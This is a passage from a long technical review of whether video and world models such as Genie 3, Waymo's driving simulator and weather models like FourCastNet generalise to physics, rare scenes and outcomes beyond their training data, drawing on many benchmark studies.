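The 10% figure comes from a fairly easy test. Each held-out group of four objects differs by only one object from 16 other groups. Since only ten groups were held out, at least seven of those 16 were in the training set of 60. A street scene can contain far more than eight kinds of object, and no driving data set will cover six sevenths of the possible combinations.

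The remaining failures often involved an object vanishing or losing its shape, and some look like case-based imitation. In a related test, the training clips showed balls colliding with each other and, separately, balls bouncing off a wall. The model could join the two events into one sequence if the bouncing clips included a red ball, but otherwise the red ball sometimes disappeared after a collision. Other errors came from ambiguity in the first frame. When a ball and a gap differ in width by about a pixel, that frame doesn't show whether the ball will fit through, so the model may generate a plausible video with the wrong outcome.

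### Small models, bare scenes and no pretraining

These experiments differ from a system like Genie 3 in almost every way. The scenes are flat shapes on a plain background, and even the largest model has only about a third as many parameters as the small version of Wan, a pretrained video model. The most important difference is that the models had no pretraining on web video. Kang and colleagues left it out on purpose, because web video might contain the very motions they wanted to test. (They did use a pretrained network to compress the frames, but it reproduced the correct videos almost exactly, so it can't account for the failures.)

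The researchers tested one pretrained model, Stable Video Diffusion, by fine-tuning it on the clips of uniform motion. Its error was 0.05 inside the training ranges and 0.91 outside, both worse than the errors of their own 90-million-parameter model. Since it did badly even on familiar speeds, it may have adapted poorly to such bare scenes, so the result is weak evidence about pretraining in general.

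Telling the model the physical quantities didn't help. In the collision experiment, Kang and colleagues gave the model the balls' starting state as numbers in one version and as a written description in another. Neither version did better than video alone inside the training ranges. Outside them, the numbers made the errors slightly larger and the text made them much larger. *PhysiCalWorld* (2026) shows a similar result in a single illustrated example, a simulated robot arm with joint damping outside the training range. A model that received the physical settings directly began to produce blurred predictions after seven steps, while one that calibrated itself from context stayed stable for all 20.

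Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How the World Evolves*, repeated the experiment on the same simulator and got the same failure from a standard video model. For uniform motion, its error in the position of the ball was 0.081 inside the training range and 0.705 outside. They also built a model that nearly closed the gap, with 0.044 inside and 0.046 outside. It reduces each frame to a short list of positions and extents, then predicts the next position in three steps:

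1. new acceleration = old acceleration + f
2. new velocity = old velocity + new acceleration
3. new position = old position + new velocity

The network learns only f, the change in acceleration. Suppose a ball is at 0, 6 and 12 in the three given frames. Its velocity is 6 and its acceleration is zero, so if f is zero, the next position is 18. The network only has to learn to output zero for a ball moving at any constant velocity, and also for one in free fall, where the acceleration is constant.

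This result supports Kang and colleagues more than it contradicts them. The model extrapolates because its designers wrote the arithmetic of motion into it, as a programmer would in a hand-built simulator. The advantage shrinks when the prediction depends more on f. After a collision, the position error rose from 0.063 inside the range to 0.104 outside. The model also draws each new frame by warping the last one it was given, which suits balls on a plain background better than a street where new objects come into view. Li, Liu and colleagues leave realistic scenes to future work.

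An ordinary video model may also contain more physical information than its output suggests. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) studied three pretrained models by running the denoising process in reverse on real videos and recording the networks' internal activity. A simple linear classifier could use this activity to tell physically possible videos from impossible ones, with about 81% accuracy for the best of the three. The same test on the compressed video that goes into the network gave 50%, no better than guessing. The activity also revealed the starting position and speed of Kang and colleagues' falling balls almost exactly.

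That still falls well short of showing that the network has learned a law. The starting speed is visible in the video, so it's no surprise that a network processing the video encodes it. To obey inertia, the network has to use that speed correctly in every later frame. Esmati and colleagues likewise caution that their classifiers do not show that a model represents physical laws. But their finding is a reason to examine separately whether a model has the right information and whether it applies the right rule.

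### A lamp in an earthquake

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) make that separation in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, the most detailed challenge to the case-based account. They fine-tuned six large pretrained video models on simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Each model receives the ceiling's movement and has to generate the lamp's swing. The training objective rewards accurate video and contains no equation of motion. Before fine-tuning, none of the six could produce a normal swing.

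The 5,206 training videos used 91 earthquake records, 15 buildings and five pendulum lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres. The test covered 400 new cases, each changing one factor, such as the earthquake, the length or the hanging object. The best model, Wan, misplaced the lamp by 18.7 millimetres on average, less than the width of one pixel. When the researchers halved, replaced or stopped the shaking six seconds into an earthquake, Wan followed the change accurately in 60 of 63 cases.

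A small average error can hide a broken law, so Li, Wang and colleagues tested three properties of a pendulum separately, in order of difficulty:

- *Resonance*: the lamp swings most when the shaking matches its natural rhythm. All six models reproduced this.
- *The arc*: because the rod is rigid, the lamp has to rise at both ends of its swing by an amount that the length of the rod determines. Five models satisfied this.
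- *Softening*: wide swings take longer than narrow ones. Five models reproduced this after two seconds of correct video.

For softening, the period of a swing is roughly

T = T₀(1 + θ²/16)

where T₀ is the period of a very small swing and θ is the largest angle, in radians. A swing of 60° takes about 7% longer than one of 10°. The effect is hard to learn from these data, because only 1% of the two-second training windows contain swings beyond 45°. To rule out simple copying, the researchers replaced the two seconds of correct video with an artificial swing whose period did not depend on its width. The generated swing still softened, though usually a little less.

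The results were very different when the models started from a single frame. Li, Wang and colleagues gave each model one image of the lamp held out at an angle and had it generate what happened after the lamp was released. From 10° and 20°, close to the resting position in the training videos, nearly every lamp swung. From 45° and 60°, only Wan reproduced the softening, in three runs out of four. Two of the others, Hunyuan and Helios, left the lamp motionless in mid-air in all 40 releases from 60°. When Hunyuan was instead given two seconds of real swinging that ended in the same position, its lamp swung correctly.

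A model can generate a wrong video even when it has learned the physical law. Predicting a pendulum's motion requires its position and velocity, and a single image doesn't show velocity. The models had to infer that a lamp in an unfamiliar position was at rest and about to fall, and most could not. *Apple-π* (2026) reports a related weakness, that video models handle single laws better than cases where the position and speed produced by one law are the starting point for another. Many generated environments start from a single image. A short clip of real motion may be a safer start, at least for scenes in which something is already moving.

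Li, Wang and colleagues also present evidence against the idea that the models copy the nearest training example. A model that did so would produce the rhythm of a pendulum from the training videos. They tested pendulums of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, both outside the training range, and calculated the length that each generated swing corresponded to. For Wan, the median error was at most 6.3%, although the nearest training lengths were at least 14% away. In three of the six models, every swing corresponded to a length beyond the training range on the correct side, and in a fourth nearly every swing did.

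There are two reasons not to read this as a refutation of Kang and colleagues. First, these tests stay closer to the training data. A pendulum's period grows with the square root of its length, so the tests reach only 7 or 8% beyond the training periods, while Kang and colleagues tested speeds up to 50% above their training maximum. Second, the pretraining data was not controlled. Nobody knows how many swinging objects of other lengths appear in the web video on which the six models were pretrained, so a case that is new to the fine-tuning data may be familiar from pretraining.

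A comparison in the study shows how much pretraining matters. Li, Wang and colleagues trained two models on the same lamp videos without a pretrained video generator. On ordinary validation cases, these models' error was about half of Wan's, and they also reproduced the softening after two seconds of video. But their swings corresponded to lengths beyond the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, compared with all 36 for Wan. Given a scene with three hanging objects, both models merged them into one in the centre, where the lamp had been in every training video, while the pretrained models kept all three. Lack of pretraining may therefore partly explain the failures of Kang and colleagues' models. Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned an older pretrained model, which failed too. Li, Wang and colleagues instead froze the original weights and trained only small additions, which may have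 preserved more of what their models had learned.

Another of the study's findings is less encouraging for simulation. All six models also received the pendulum's length as a number, and they largely ignored it. When the researchers changed this number so that the period should have changed by 17%, Wan's period changed by about 0.3%. In training, each combination of lamp and rod always came with the same number, so the picture alone was enough to determine the period. A video model could likewise ignore a friction setting unless its training data include scenes that look alike but differ in friction.

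The models were also poor at sudden events. Li, Wang and colleagues trained a version of Wan on videos of a block that rocks and strikes the floor. The block should lose rotational speed at each impact, but the generated block lost only 31% of the correct amount, and more denoising steps didn't fix this. The researchers suggest that impacts are hard to learn because they are so brief, while a swing gives evidence of its law throughout the video. This matters for driving simulators because most of the important events in driving are brief.

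### Cyclones removed from the record

The controlled training data discussed so far came from simulators. One of the clearest controlled tests on real-world records comes from weather forecasting. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied FourCastNet, a learned simulator that takes 20 atmospheric variables from around the globe, predicts their values six hours later, and uses its own prediction as the next input. FourCastNet is not a video model, but it too learned from records how one moment follows another.

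Sun and colleagues took training data from 1979 to 2015 and removed every sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centre, so this removed roughly all the samples with a tropical cyclone of Category 3, 4 or 5. Because this cut the data by a quarter, they also trained a control model on data with the same amount of other weather removed. They then had the models forecast 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

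With the full data or the control data, FourCastNet predicted the growth of these storms fairly well, although it tended to make them too weak. The version trained without the strong cyclones predicted that these storms would stop intensifying at around 980 hectopascals. When a forecast started with a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Kang and colleagues' models similarly shifted unfamiliar speeds towards familiar ones. Nothing in the forecast indicated a problem, and this version scored about as well as the others on global weather.

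Sun and colleagues tested only one model, because every version had to be trained from scratch, but they expect others that learn in the same way to share the problem. Newer models have improved at forecasting cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports that one of them, FGN, predicted the tracks of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than a leading physics-based system. But the comparison used existing models and no class of storm was withheld from their training, so it doesn't show whether the newer models could forecast a storm stronger than any in their data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) still describes this as an open question for data-driven models.

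The result changed when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. FourCastNet predicted that unseen Category 5 storms in that basin would intensify, in many cases to well below 970 hectopascals. It was less accurate than when trained on the full data, but did about as well for three of the 13 western Pacific storms. This is recombination, because the training data covered strong cyclones and the basin, but not strong cyclones in that basin.

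The version without strong tropical cyclones in its training data had still been trained on many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these didn't help it with strong tropical cyclones. Sun and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the two kinds of storm work. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from the heat released when water vapour condenses, and its strongest winds blow close to the centre. Storms at higher latitudes get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, and their winds are often light even where the pressure is very low.

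## Can it show objects and scenes that were never filmed together?

FourCastNet could forecast strong cyclones in an ocean basin where its training data had none, because it had learned about such storms elsewhere. Waymo relies on the same kind of transfer in the Waymo World Model, its driving simulator based on Genie 3. In demonstrations Waymo published, the model generates a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a palm-lined street under snow, and an encounter with an elephant. These videos are evidence of what the model can depict, but they don't establish whether a simulated car would slide correctly on that snow.

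### Waymo's elephant

According to Waymo, most simulation models in the industry are trained from scratch on recordings from a company's own cars, which limits them to what those cars encountered. Waymo's cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, but mostly in large American cities, where they are unlikely to record an elephant. Genie 3 was trained on a much broader collection of video, and Waymo says this lets it simulate situations that its fleet never observed. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) similarly criticizes simulators that reconstruct a recorded scene, because the original recording limits what they can show.

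*HelloWorld* (2026), a technical report on another driving simulator, shows how unbalanced driving recordings can be. The simulator's developers started with 1.9 million 40-second clips, about 21,000 hours. About 83% were tagged "straight road", and only 3.7% were tagged for rain. The developers kept every usable clip with a rare tag, such as animals or standing water, and discarded most of the ordinary ones, which raised the share of rain to 13.9%. But balancing can't add situations that no car recorded. To broaden the data, they added general video, including walking tours, house tours and games, which made up about 65% of the short clips in the first stage of training.

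The camera image of the elephant requires little that is new. Wildlife films show elephants from every side, dashcam videos show streets, and many clips show a large animal walking towards the camera. Tourists on safari also film elephants on roads through the windscreen, so Genie 3's pretraining data may well contain the whole combination. Outsiders can't check, because Google has not published the data. An elephant recorded by Waymo's own sensors, with lidar and several cameras at fixed positions on the car all recording at once, is almost certainly new.

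### From video to laser points

A lidar sensor measures the distance to surfaces by timing the reflections of laser pulses, which produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Ordinary web video contains no such measurements. Waymo says its post-training (the further training that adapted Genie 3 to driving) transfers knowledge from two-dimensional video into lidar output, but its announcement doesn't explain how.

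*HelloWorld* describes one way to do it:

1. Cars record the same moments with seven cameras and with lidar.
2. A program turns each lidar sweep into a grid, in which every cell represents a direction and holds the distance to the nearest surface and the strength of the reflection.
3. A diffusion model learns to generate this grid from the seven camera images.
4. In the simulator, the diffusion model receives generated camera images in place of recorded ones.

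If the fleet never encountered an elephant, none of the recordings in step 1 contains one. The lidar model then has to rely on what it learned from lorries, walls and pedestrians about how an object's appearance relates to its distance. This could work well for the elephant's shape, since the same geometry applies to any solid object. The strength of the reflection is harder to predict because it depends on how the surface responds to the laser, which is usually infrared, and a colour image doesn't show that.

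The result is also difficult to check. HelloWorld's developers acknowledge that the lidar it generates for generated video has no matching real scan, so they can measure accuracy only on scenes that a car recorded. Measuring the error in the points generated for an elephant, for example, would require driving a sensor-equipped car up to a real one.

Waymo published videos and interactive 3D views of the generated points, including those for the elephant, but no benchmark results or independent evaluations, as The Decoder noted in *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. The elephant looks convincing, but the page doesn't show how many attempts it took or how often similar prompts fail. The most useful missing measurement is whether Waymo's driving software reacts to a generated animal as it would to a real one. This matters because the company uses simulation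 for training as well as testing, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

Waymo's model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation that covers all of the car's sensors. Waymo says this gives the highest degree of realism and factuality because the scene comes from actual footage. By the same reasoning, a scene generated from a text prompt alone deserves less trust. *HelloWorld*, which appeared some months later, is more explicit about how much remains to be done. It says a validated driving simulation needs not only generated sensor data but also traffic that reacts, a model of how the car responds to its controls, and measurements with a driving policy in the loop.

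### Drawings and tigers

Google DeepMind had made a broader claim for an earlier model. In *Genie 2*, Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) wrote that the model's "out-of-distribution generalization capabilities" let it turn concept art and drawings into interactive worlds. One drawing showed a savanna with baobab trees, insect-like creatures and floating robots that resembled jellyfish.

The distribution here can only be that of Genie 2's training videos, and the scene is new in its appearance. The announcement describes the training data only as a large-scale video dataset, so it's unclear how unusual the drawing was for the model. If the videos included many games with a painted or cartoon look, the drawing was not very different from what the model was trained on.

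In most of the examples, Imagen 3, a separate model with its own training data, generated the starting image from text. That image already showed the robot in ancient Egypt, so Genie 2 had to keep the robot recognisable as it moved and fill in whatever came into view. This is still an achievement if the style is unfamiliar, but a narrower one than inventing the scene. It also sometimes failed. In one of the outtakes that Parker-Holder and colleagues published, a character who should have been snowboarding did parkour instead.

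*Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) shows generated tigers and horses on the road and calls them long-tail scenes, meaning situations that are each rare in traffic. Tigers are common in wildlife video, so whether they were rare in the model's training data depends on how much general video it included. The model can also take the first camera frames as input. If the tiger is already in those frames, the model only has to animate it.

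Xiaomi's evidence for these scenes consists of pictures. Its numerical scores measure how closely a set of generated images or videos resembles a set of real ones from nuScenes, a public collection of ordinary city driving. The model had the best video score among the systems compared, but that is not evidence that it can generate realistic tigers. A model that put tigers into the nuScenes streets would probably score worse, however realistic they looked.

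### How rare is too rare?

Research on image recognition provides a starting point. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) relates how often a concept appears in a model's pretraining data to how well the model handles it. Performance rises in equal steps only when the number of examples multiplies, which corresponds roughly to

accuracy = a + b · log₁₀(n)

where n is the number of training examples that contain the concept, and a and b are constants. Suppose b is 10 percentage points. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 then adds 10 points, and the next 10 points require 10,000 examples. The formula has no value at n = 0, but the paper reports separately that concepts with no examples did markedly worse than the rest. These results are for choosing the right label for a picture, which is a different task from drawing one.

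Image generators show a similar pattern. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used a network that breaks images down into recurring visual features to compare how strongly each feature appears in real and generated images. In four image models, the rarer features tended to show larger mismatches. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) is closer to the problem of the elephant in the street because it tests combinations. It prompted image models to show pairs of nouns, chosen from across the range of frequencies in a training set. The models succeeded more often when the nouns were more common. The paper calls the rare nouns that are hard to combine with others "inert concepts".

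If video models behave the same way, the elephant is a fairly easy test, because few wild animals appear in more videos. An overturned beet harvester would be harder, although a car in farming country is more likely to encounter one than an elephant.

A model may also need a minimum number of examples of a concept before it can produce a recognisable version of it. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) calls this minimum, counted in training images, the *imitation threshold*. Measuring it directly would mean training many copies of a model with different numbers of images, which costs too much. The paper instead estimates it by counting how often different concepts occur in the training data and scoring how well the model imitates each. One set of examples shows celebrities with between 3 and 90,000 training images.

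This shortcut works only if the concepts are otherwise about equally hard to learn. A threshold for celebrities also wouldn't apply to driving, because people recognise a particular person in a portrait only when the fine details are right, but they can recognise tumbleweed from a rough ball of twigs.

### When the common version takes over

A scene can also be too rare even when all of its parts are common. *RADIANCE* (2026), a paper on image generation, calls this *compositional rarity* and gives the example of a dolphin with thorns. The model can generate dolphins and thorns separately, but dolphins without thorns are so common in the training data that the thorns tend to disappear during generation.

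Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *DCR*, tested video models for the same problem. They wrote 400 prompts for scenes that are physically plausible but rare, such as a rainbow at night, a glowing clay pot and a snowy beach. They used GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, to judge whether each video showed the common version instead, such as a beach without snow. This happened in 47% of videos from the open model Mochi, 37.5% from HunyuanVideo and 52% from CogVideoX.

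The snowy beach prompt is much like Waymo's snowy palm street, so these failure rates are a reason to be cautious about demonstrations. If a model fails 47% of the time and each attempt is independent, three attempts will produce at least one good video about 90% of the time. (Real attempts are probably not independent, since some prompts are harder than others.) A model that often fails can therefore still produce a gallery of successes. The failures matter less to an engineer who inspects each scene, but a developer who automatically generates 1,000 snowy beaches and doesn't check them may train a policy on several hundred beaches without snow.

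Kang and Zwicker also built a correction that requires no retraining. Text-to-video models normally exaggerate the effect of the prompt. At each denoising step, the program compares the network's prediction with the prompt to its prediction without one, and multiplies the difference by a constant. Call the result Δ. The correction adds a prediction for the common version of the scene, such as "a tropical beach", and calculates the direction a that leads from the rare version towards the common one. It then uses

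Δ* = Δ − λa

in place of Δ. The factor λ is zero unless Δ points partly in the direction of a, so the correction acts only when the prompt's own effect leans towards the common scene. It is also weak in the early steps, because interfering while the overall layout forms spoils the picture.

With this correction, Mochi's failure rate fell from 47% to 31%. The network had not changed, so it must already have been able to depict many of the scenes it normally missed. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) similarly reports that a modified version of CogVideoX shows a fox playing the piano when the standard version does not. A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that the training data lacked what the scene required.

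But this kind of guidance can't add an object that the model never learned. *Moving Alphabet* (2026), a controlled study of training data for text-to-video models, recommends using diverse and balanced data from the start rather than relying on guidance or later fine-tuning to make up for poor pretraining.

The percentages from *DCR* are approximate, because GPT-4o belongs to the same family of models that wrote the common versions of the prompts, and Kang and Zwicker leave checks by human viewers to future work. They also used models that other groups had trained, so they presumably judged how rare each scene was instead of counting examples in the training videos. The results still fit the earlier experiments with balls, in which an unfamiliar combination of colour and shape turned into a familiar one.

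### Scenes that no camera could have recorded

Some researchers ask for impossible events, which a model can't have learned from straightforward recordings. In *Impossible Videos*, Bai, Ci and Shou (2025) wrote 260 prompts in 14 categories, describing events that break physical, biological, geographical or social laws, and ran them through ten video models. In one prompt, somebody pours milk into a half-full glass and the level doesn't rise.

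Impossible events may still appear in the training data. Web video includes animation and special effects, and a clip of breaking glass played backwards shows a glass reassembling itself. Bai and colleagues also class snow in Singapore as impossible, although a single altered photograph could show it. In the milk example, by contrast, every frame looks normal and only the sequence is wrong.

A newer test scores these two kinds of difficulty separately. *BRITE* (Tilak, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used 100 prompts, such as a barking cat, a patient diagnosing a doctor and shattered glass that reassembles. Five commercial models each made one video per prompt. The researchers broke the prompts into 1,364 yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a snail and whether it moves unnaturally fast. Two people watched the videos and answered independently, then settled disagreements together. *BRITE*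 avoided automated judges because they tend to report the ordinary event instead of what the video shows. The same criticism applies to the use of GPT-4o in *DCR*.

The scores are the share of answers that matched the prompt:

| Model | Subject | Environment | Action | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Sora 2 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
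| Qwen 3 Max | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| PixVerse 5.5 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The overall scores also cover sound, which was hard for every model that produced it. Runway's model doesn't generate sound, which probably explains why it ranks first overall even though Sora 2 did slightly better on subjects and actions.

All five models were much better at showing the subjects and environments described in the prompt than at showing the actions. Their average scores were 0.90 for subjects, 0.94 for environments and 0.59 for actions. Genie 2 failed in the same way with its snowboarder.

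Actions might be harder to generate than objects even in ordinary videos, and *BRITE* has no ordinary prompts for comparison. But its prompts that reverse social roles can serve as a rough control, since a video of a patient diagnosing a doctor needs only ordinary movements. For each model, the subject score was higher than the action score in 7 to 10 of the 25 videos with reversed roles, compared with 20 to 22 of the 25 videos with an altered flow of time. So much of the gap between the two scores probably arises because the movements are unfamiliar.

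The scores may somewhat overstate the models' ability. The researchers removed prompts that combined several conflicting rules or went beyond what current models can do, such as honey that takes hours to fall. They also scored unclear videos in the model's favor.

An older test, *T2VPhysBench* (2025), asked ten models for videos that break physical laws, and all of them did poorly. The paper concludes that the models match patterns and don't understand physics. That doesn't follow from this result alone, because a model that had learned gravity well might also do poorly at showing a ball falling upwards. A driving simulator needs to show movements that are rare but possible, not impossible ones.

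Waymo's demonstrations include a broken-down truck that faces the wrong way and blocks the road, and a reckless driver who leaves the road. The truck scene mainly requires placing familiar objects, which current models do well. The driver scene also requires unusual motion, and *BRITE* suggests that a model is more likely to produce something ordinary in that case.

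## Does it get the outcome right when the situation is unfamiliar?

A generated scene can show the right objects moving plausibly and still get the outcome wrong. If a robot in a generated kitchen leaves a cup too far over the edge of a table, the cup should fall, but it should stay if the robot leaves it slightly further in. A policy learns from these outcomes, so when they are wrong it learns the wrong lesson, even if the kitchen looks realistic.

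### Tools that people rarely use that way

*TAILOR* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests outcomes that are rare in video but easy for a person to predict. It pairs each of 80 everyday tasks with five tools: the usual one, two that are unusual but workable, and two that cannot work. For example, a heavy book can drive in a nail, but a sponge cannot cut a carrot. GPT-5, a language model, proposed the tasks and tools, and people checked and corrected them.

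For each combination, the researchers wrote one prompt that described only the attempt and another that also stated the result. People then answered a checklist of questions about each video, such as whether the nail went in and whether the movement was continuous. The table shows the share of checklist items about the interaction that each model satisfied, first for prompts that left out the result and then for prompts that stated it.

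| Model | Usual tool | Unusual but workable tool | Tool that cannot work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 47% / 56% | 34% / 29% | 20% / 27% |
| Wan 2.2 | 51% / 58% | 28% / 36% | 30% / 26% |
| Sora 2 | 72% / 70% | 49% / 46% | 45% / 47% |
| Veo 3.1 | 80% / 79% | 47% / 45% | 42% / 44% |

All four models did much worse with unusual tools, and most did worse still with tools that cannot work. In one failed video, a soft tool pressed against a walnut should flatten and leave the nut whole, but the tool keeps its shape and the walnut suddenly cracks, although nothing has hit it hard enough. Most videos of people cracking walnuts presumably end with the nut open, so the model has produced that ending in a scene where it cannot happen. Li, Hong and colleagues argue that models learn such pairings of tool and result as whole patterns and don't break them down into properties such as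 rigidity and sharpness.

A tendency to produce the usual ending doesn't explain the failures with unusual tools that work, because the usual ending is correct in those cases. In those videos, the tool itself was often depicted incorrectly. For example, a book might strike the nail, then bend like something soft and never drive it in. When the outcome was withheld, scores for showing the right tool, properties and layout fell by 22 points on average between usual and unusual tools, and scores for the interaction fell by 23. Much of the difficulty may therefore lie in depicting the tool properly rather than in getting the outcome right.

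Stating the outcome in the prompt changed the average for each kind of tool by at most about three points. The differences are too small to support Li, Hong and colleagues' claim that video models often did worse when the prompt stated the outcome, especially as people rated videos for only 80 of the benchmark's 1,600 prompts.

### Nearly identical pictures with opposite futures

A model might fail with a sponge and a carrot because it has no similar footage, or because it can't work out what a soft object does to a hard one. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids the first problem by using ordinary scenes. It uses 300 pairs of starting images that look almost the same but lead to opposite outcomes. In one pair, a 20-centimetre cube sits at the edge of a desk. Its centre of mass is 2.9 centimetres inside the edge in the first image, so it stays, and 2.9 centimetres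 past the edge in the second, so it falls. Other pairs show a ball slightly wider or narrower than a pipe, or a seesaw with one weight moved.

Half of the pairs are scenes built in MuJoCo, and the other half show realistic everyday scenes, mostly in edited photographs or synthetic stills. Each of 11 video models generated one video per image, from a prompt that named both possible outcomes without indicating which was correct. Two AI judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash, identified the outcome of each video. A model solved a pair only if both judges found the correct outcome in both videos.

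Random guessing would solve 25% of the pairs. The best model, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 18.3%, the average of its scores on realistic pairs (31.3%) and simulated pairs (5.3%). No model scored higher than 5.3% on the simulated pairs. Model size, newer versions and training aimed at physics or reasoning made little difference.

It may seem odd that a model can do worse than guessing, but the 25% assumes a guesser with no preference between the outcomes. Suppose a model makes the cube fall with probability p, whatever the image shows. It solves the pair only if the cube stays in the first video and falls in the second:

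pair accuracy = (1 − p) × p

This equals 25% when p is 0.5, 9% when p is 0.9, and zero if the cube always falls. The models were roughly this one-sided. Among pairs with clear outcomes, 89% of the simulated pairs and 72% of the realistic ones ended the same way in both videos, so one video in each of those pairs had to be wrong.

In the remaining pairs, the models produced two different outcomes. Across all 11 models, these were the right way round in 60 simulated pairs and reversed in 42, not much better than chance. In realistic pairs, they were the right way round 307 times and reversed 55 times, so the models do get some useful information from realistic scenes. Luo and colleagues attribute this to familiar visual cues, such as a ring that is clearly wider than its post. On average, models solved 52.7% of pairs that tested whether one cup would fit inside another, but only 4.5% of those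 that tested whether an object would drop off a table.

### Why the control steps matter

A model could solve a pair by luck. If it reacted to any small change in the image, it would often produce two different outcomes, and sometimes they would be the right way round. To rule this out, Luo and colleagues moved the objects in the simulated scenes through four equally spaced positions, two on each side of the tipping point. Each step changes the image by the same amount, but only the middle step changes the correct outcome. A model that has located the tipping point should change its outcome only at that step.

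None of the 11 video models changed its outcome significantly more often on the middle step than on the other steps, and the two rates were within seven percentage points of each other for every model. By contrast, when Gemini 3.6 Flash was given the same images and answered in words, it changed its answer on 61% of the middle steps and 15% of the others. The images therefore contain enough information to predict the outcome. In a further test with 30 positions per scene, position hardly affected the outcomes of three video models, even far from the tipping point.

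Boxes on desks, dominoes and seesaws are common sights, unlike an elephant on a city street, so a lack of footage can't fully explain the errors. Six of the 11 models made the cube fall in both videos of the pair described above, and common footage might have contributed. People seldom film a box that just sits on a desk, so a fall could be the more likely continuation, although Luo and colleagues didn't test this. Ordinary video also rarely includes two almost identical scenes that end differently, which would be the most useful comparison.

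All of these videos started from a single image, and most involved rigid objects. Some of the 11 models might do better with a short clip of real motion, as one model did with the lamp in the earthquake.

### Drawing an outcome and working it out

A model can fail because it predicts the wrong outcome or because it can't draw the right one. To separate these causes, Luo and colleagues ran the 300 pairs again with the correct outcome stated in the prompt, such as "the box tips over the edge and falls to the floor". The best model's accuracy rose from 18.3% to 73.7%. Only one judge scored this version, and scoring with that judge alone is slightly more lenient. Without the answer in the prompt, it would have given the same model 34.7% on realistic pairs instead of 31.3%.

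Most of the best model's failures therefore came from not working out the outcome correctly. It could usually draw a falling box when the prompt asked for one, although it still failed on more than a quarter of the pairs. In a generated environment, the outcome depends on what the agent does, so nobody can write it into the prompt in advance.

The improvement is surprising because stating the outcome hardly helped in *TAILOR*. The likely reason for the difference is that falling boxes are a more common sight than soft tools flattening against walnuts. If so, video models have trouble predicting the outcome in ordinary scenes, and in unusual ones they also have trouble rendering it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different scoring and mostly different models, and *TAILOR* generated its videos from text alone.

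Luo and colleagues trace the problem mainly to reading the initial state, such as how far the box hangs over the edge. When they had Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, write programs to measure the image, it solved 93.3% of the realistic pairs. Adding a physics simulation changed only 4 of 761 answers, so the model had little trouble with the physics once it had the measurements.

That holds for a model that can reason in words and code, but a video model may not be able to use measurements even when it has them. *Apple-π* tested this by writing quantities such as mass and speed onto the first frame. One model, VBVR-Wan2.2, scored 0.923 out of 1 for reproducing these labels but only 0.201 for generating the motion that follows from them. The two scores measure different things, so the size of the gap means little, but they show that the model could reproduce the numbers well and still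 generate the motion poorly.

### Forty physics experiments

A video model can correctly show an object falling off a table but get the motion wrong. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured the motion itself. Eight video models were given the same starting images and prompts for 40 experiments, and each generated four videos per experiment, 1,280 in all. Software then tracked the objects and checked whether their positions, angles or timing followed the relevant physical law.

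For example, the period of a pendulum grows with the square root of its length, so a pendulum four times as long as another should take twice as long to swing. The error is

e = |(T₁/T₂)² / (L₁/L₂) − 1|

where T₁ and T₂ are the periods and L₁ and L₂ the lengths. This needs no ruler or clock, since the ratios are the same in pixels and frames as in metres and seconds. If the longer pendulum takes only 1.8 times as long, e is 0.19. The formula 1 / (1 + e/0.20) turns this into a score of 0.51, so a 10% error in the period costs about half the marks.

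Physics makes up 85% of the overall score and visual consistency the other 15%. If a video's consistency is below 80 out of 100, its physics doesn't count. The best model, Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100 and the worst, CogVideoX1.5, scored 18.81. The results varied even more between experiments:

| Experiment | Highest score | Lowest score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Water level in connected vessels | 99.0 | 93.1 |
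| Repulsion of charged spheres | 98.3 | 10.9 |
| Reflection of light | 96.2 | 0.0 |
| Water level as ice melts | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Free fall | 34.5 | 18.0 |
| Collision of equal masses | 26.1 | 5.0 |
| Water level as ice containing a stone melts | 15.0 | 0.0 |

While the ice carries the stone, the stone displaces its own weight in water. After the ice melts, the stone sinks and displaces only its own volume, which is less, so the water level drops. No model received any credit for physics on this task. Few people have filmed the experiment, which may partly explain the result.

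Rarity can't explain the low scores on free fall, which is one of the most common events in video. A falling object should cover 1, 4 and 9 units of distance after 1, 2 and 3 units of time. The free-fall videos scored only 26.6 on average, and at least 12 of those points came from the consistency check, which every video passed. Small video models trained by Kang and colleagues reproduced falling balls accurately within their training range, so video models can learn this motion. Connected vessels were easy for all eight models, perhaps because a fairly stable scene is enough to satisfy the law, as Gao and colleagues suggest.

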